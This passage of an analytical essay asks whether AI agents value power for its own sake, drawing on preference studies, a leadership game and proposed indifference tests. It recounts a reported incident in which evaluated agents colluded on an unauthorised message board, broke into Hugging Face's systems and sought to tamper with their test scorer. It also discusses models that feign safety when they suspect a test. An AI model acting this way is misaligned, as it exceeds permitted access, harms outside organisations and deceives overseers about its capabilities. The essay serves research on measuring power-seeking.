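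*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes that an agent maximising empowerment calculates how it could affect the world without necessarily doing so. In the earlier fork example, a junction led to three end states. If the agent could also wait at the junction, it would have four possible next positions there and an empowerment of 2 bits. In an end state, its empowerment would be zero. An agent designed to maximise empowerment would therefore stay at the junction, whereas the agents in Turner's theorems pass through it to reach the end state they want.

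For such an agent, control is a final goal, even if its designers chose that goal because control is usually useful. Designers can also combine empowerment with other goals. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes versions that trade empowerment off against a reward, which resembles adding *wP* to a person's utility.

But empowerment is closer to control than to power over others. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an "egoistic" agent maximises its own empowerment, while an "altruistic" one maximises another agent's. The altruistic agent is trying to leave the other agent with more options, not to increase its own influence over it. An empowerment goal could therefore make an agent helpful, depending on whose empowerment the designers choose.

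### What language models choose

Most language models don't have an explicit objective like this, so researchers have to infer what the models prefer. *Utility Engineering* asks models to choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and becoming Chief Technology Officer of Google. It then assigns each outcome the utility that best fits the choices.

The study also scores each outcome by how much coercive power, which relies on physical force, and non-coercive power it would give an AI system. Across models, the correlation between utility and non-coercive power was moderately high and did not rise or fall as models became more capable. More capable models tended to assign low utility to outcomes that gave them coercive power, with some exceptions.

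These correlations don't show that the models value power for its own sake. Becoming a technology chief brings money, status and interesting work as well as power. A model might favor the job for any of these, or only because it has learned that most people would prefer the job to a kayak.

A test in the same study could help answer this. It describes 20 situations in which one of two starting states leads to one of two final states. One starting state might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. If a model values the starting states only as means, the utilities it assigns them should match these chances. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the experimenters replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

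The study doesn't apply this test to power specifically. Researchers could do so by comparing two starting states that have the same chance of a good outcome, only one of which gives the model authority. If the model preferred the state with authority, the difference in utility would be its equivalent of *d*.

Other tests use direct questions about power. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on methods for steering models' answers, scores responses to questions about gaining power from 1 to 4. A model gets 1 for rejecting the power, 3 for accepting it within ethical limits, and 4 for willingness to pursue it without considering ethical risks. *Cortex* (2026) uses a similar scale. A model that wanted power only to cure a disease could score as highly as one that wanted it for its own sake. The questions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) even refer to influence,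 authority and control "to achieve your goals", which presents power explicitly as a means.

Economic games provide evidence from the choices agents make under set rules. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, all using the language model GPT-6 Luna. An agent could work alone, join a group or volunteer to lead one. Group members shared a fixed cost, and leaders could take payoffs from their followers.

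In the 4,551 situations where Luna had to decide whether to volunteer, it did so 96.53% of the time. When the experimenters presented the same situations to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, it volunteered 99.17% of the time. This looks like a strong appetite for power until one calculates the payoffs. An agent working alone loses 1 point per round. In a group of five, each member's share of the cost is 0.2, but followers lose another 0.6 for giving up control. The results for one round are:

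| Role in a group of five | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader who takes nothing | −0.2 |
| Follower from whom the leader takes nothing | −0.8 |
| Leader who takes 0.4 from each follower | 1.4 |
| Follower from whom the leader takes 0.4 | −1.2 |

An agent that cared only about points would therefore have good reason to volunteer. The payoffs also penalize giving up control, so a model could avoid being a follower without disliking the role.

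The models differed more in how they led. In 1,988 situations, Sol started taking points from at least one additional follower 41.80% of the time, and Luna 31.79%. When Sol did this and Luna didn't, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow if members left, while Sol's more often mentioned that new members could replace them. Both considerations are instrumental, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that the explanations don't establish what caused the decisions.

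A game that tests whether an agent wants power for its own sake would have to give leaders and followers the same reward and remove the penalty for giving up control. The leader would then choose between outcomes ranked equally in the model. None of these studies holds the results of power fixed in this way, so none distinguishes wanting power as a means from wanting it as an end.

### Breaking into computers to pass a test

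An incident in July 2026 shows how far agents may go for power that is useful to them. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR (2026) and Redwood Research examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack.

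Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or wanted shared computing resources and login details. Access to Hugging Face was apparently a means to a better score.

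Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that valued its own power above all else would have been reluctant to do this, though agents that expected to fail anyway may have had little to lose.

The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them, and almost all of it covers a single week. METR also had to delegate much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". A desire for power for its own sake could have added to the agents' interest in the attack without appearing in their stated reasons. But the instrumental motive is enough to explain what happened, so the incident doesn't particularly support Turner's argument. It also shows that an agent can seek power in harmful ways without valuing it for its own sake.

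### Why the motive matters

If an agent wants power only as a means, designers can reduce its interest in power by limiting its goal. Suppose an agent has a task worth 1 point and a 99% chance of success. Access to other computers would raise its chance to 99.5%, but the agent would lose 0.02 points by getting it. The access is worth only 0.005 points as a means, so the agent does without it. After the task is finished, the access is worth nothing to it.

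Now suppose the agent also values having the access itself at 0.05 points. The access is then worth 0.055 points in total, so the agent gives up 0.02 points to get it. Making the task smaller or easier can't bring that value below 0.05, and the agent still has a reason to seek access after finishing the task. To stop it, the designers would have to increase the points it must give up, block the access or change what the agent wants.

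Limiting a goal doesn't always prevent instrumental power-seeking either. An agent that has to keep 100 paperclips safe forever might seek power to protect them, as Hobbes's farmer did to protect her harvest. Designers would also have to limit how long the agent cares about the result and how much it values becoming slightly more certain of success when it is already nearly certain.

Wanting power for its own sake isn't necessarily more dangerous than wanting it as a means. A penalty of 0.06 points would deter the agent in this example, whereas an agent with an enormous goal might accept almost any penalty to gain power that helped it succeed. In Turner's mild case, a system could value power for its own sake and do little more than waste computing time.

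### An indifference test for a model

Researchers could adapt the two-step test from the six-country study to find out whether a model has such a taste. In the first step, they would look for two ways of paying a pair of strangers that the model ranks equally. They would ask it to choose between the two repeatedly, in new conversations and with the options in either order, and adjust the amounts until it chose each one half the time. *Utility Engineering* uses a similar method to find how much delayed money a model values as highly as $1,000 now.

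In the second step, the model could leave the choice to a coin toss or pay to make the choice itself. If it regularly paid to choose, it would seem to value deciding for its own sake.

It is hard to choose what a model should give up in exchange for power, because the model has to care about losing it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models rewards for high-quality work. The models did no better work when offered outcomes they had said they strongly preferred than when offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. A model that spends 100 imaginary dollars may therefore be giving up nothing it values. A better choice might be part of a limited budget of actions that an agent needs for a task it was trained to complete. The experimenters would first have to show that the agent conserves those actions when it can't exchange them for anything.

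Even then, a model might choose because it learned to answer questions rather than let a coin decide. Researchers could test this by adding rounds in which the payments go to two accounts that nobody owns. If the model paid to choose in 30% of rounds with real recipients and 28% with empty accounts, there would be little evidence that it wants power over people. Such comparisons are easy to run with models, since researchers can start each one with a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the others. This also removes the problem of people always doing the tasks in the same order.

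*Imitated answers* are harder to rule out. A model that has read about experiments like these might reproduce what human participants did, and one trained to deny any interest in power might always choose the coin. Experimenters could disguise the test by building the choice into an ordinary task, such as assigning computing time to two users, and by changing the amounts and the wording. If the amount the model would give up to choose varied widely between versions, it would be a poor measure of a stable preference.

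A model may also *detect that it is being tested*. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how a scorer would judge them. An agent that suspects a test of power-seeking might give up a decision in order to look safe, which again makes keeping the decision useful or harmful as a means. The experimenters could compare versions that seem more and less like tests, but a capable agent might recognise all of them as tests.

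To test Turner's argument itself, researchers would also need to vary the training. They could train one copy of a model on tasks that require gaining control of resources, and another on equally rewarding tasks that don't. Both copies would then take the indifference test in an unfamiliar setting where control brings no advantage. If the first copy consistently gave up more to decide, and learned new ways to control the decision when the old ones stopped working, training would probably have given it a desire for power that the second copy lacked.
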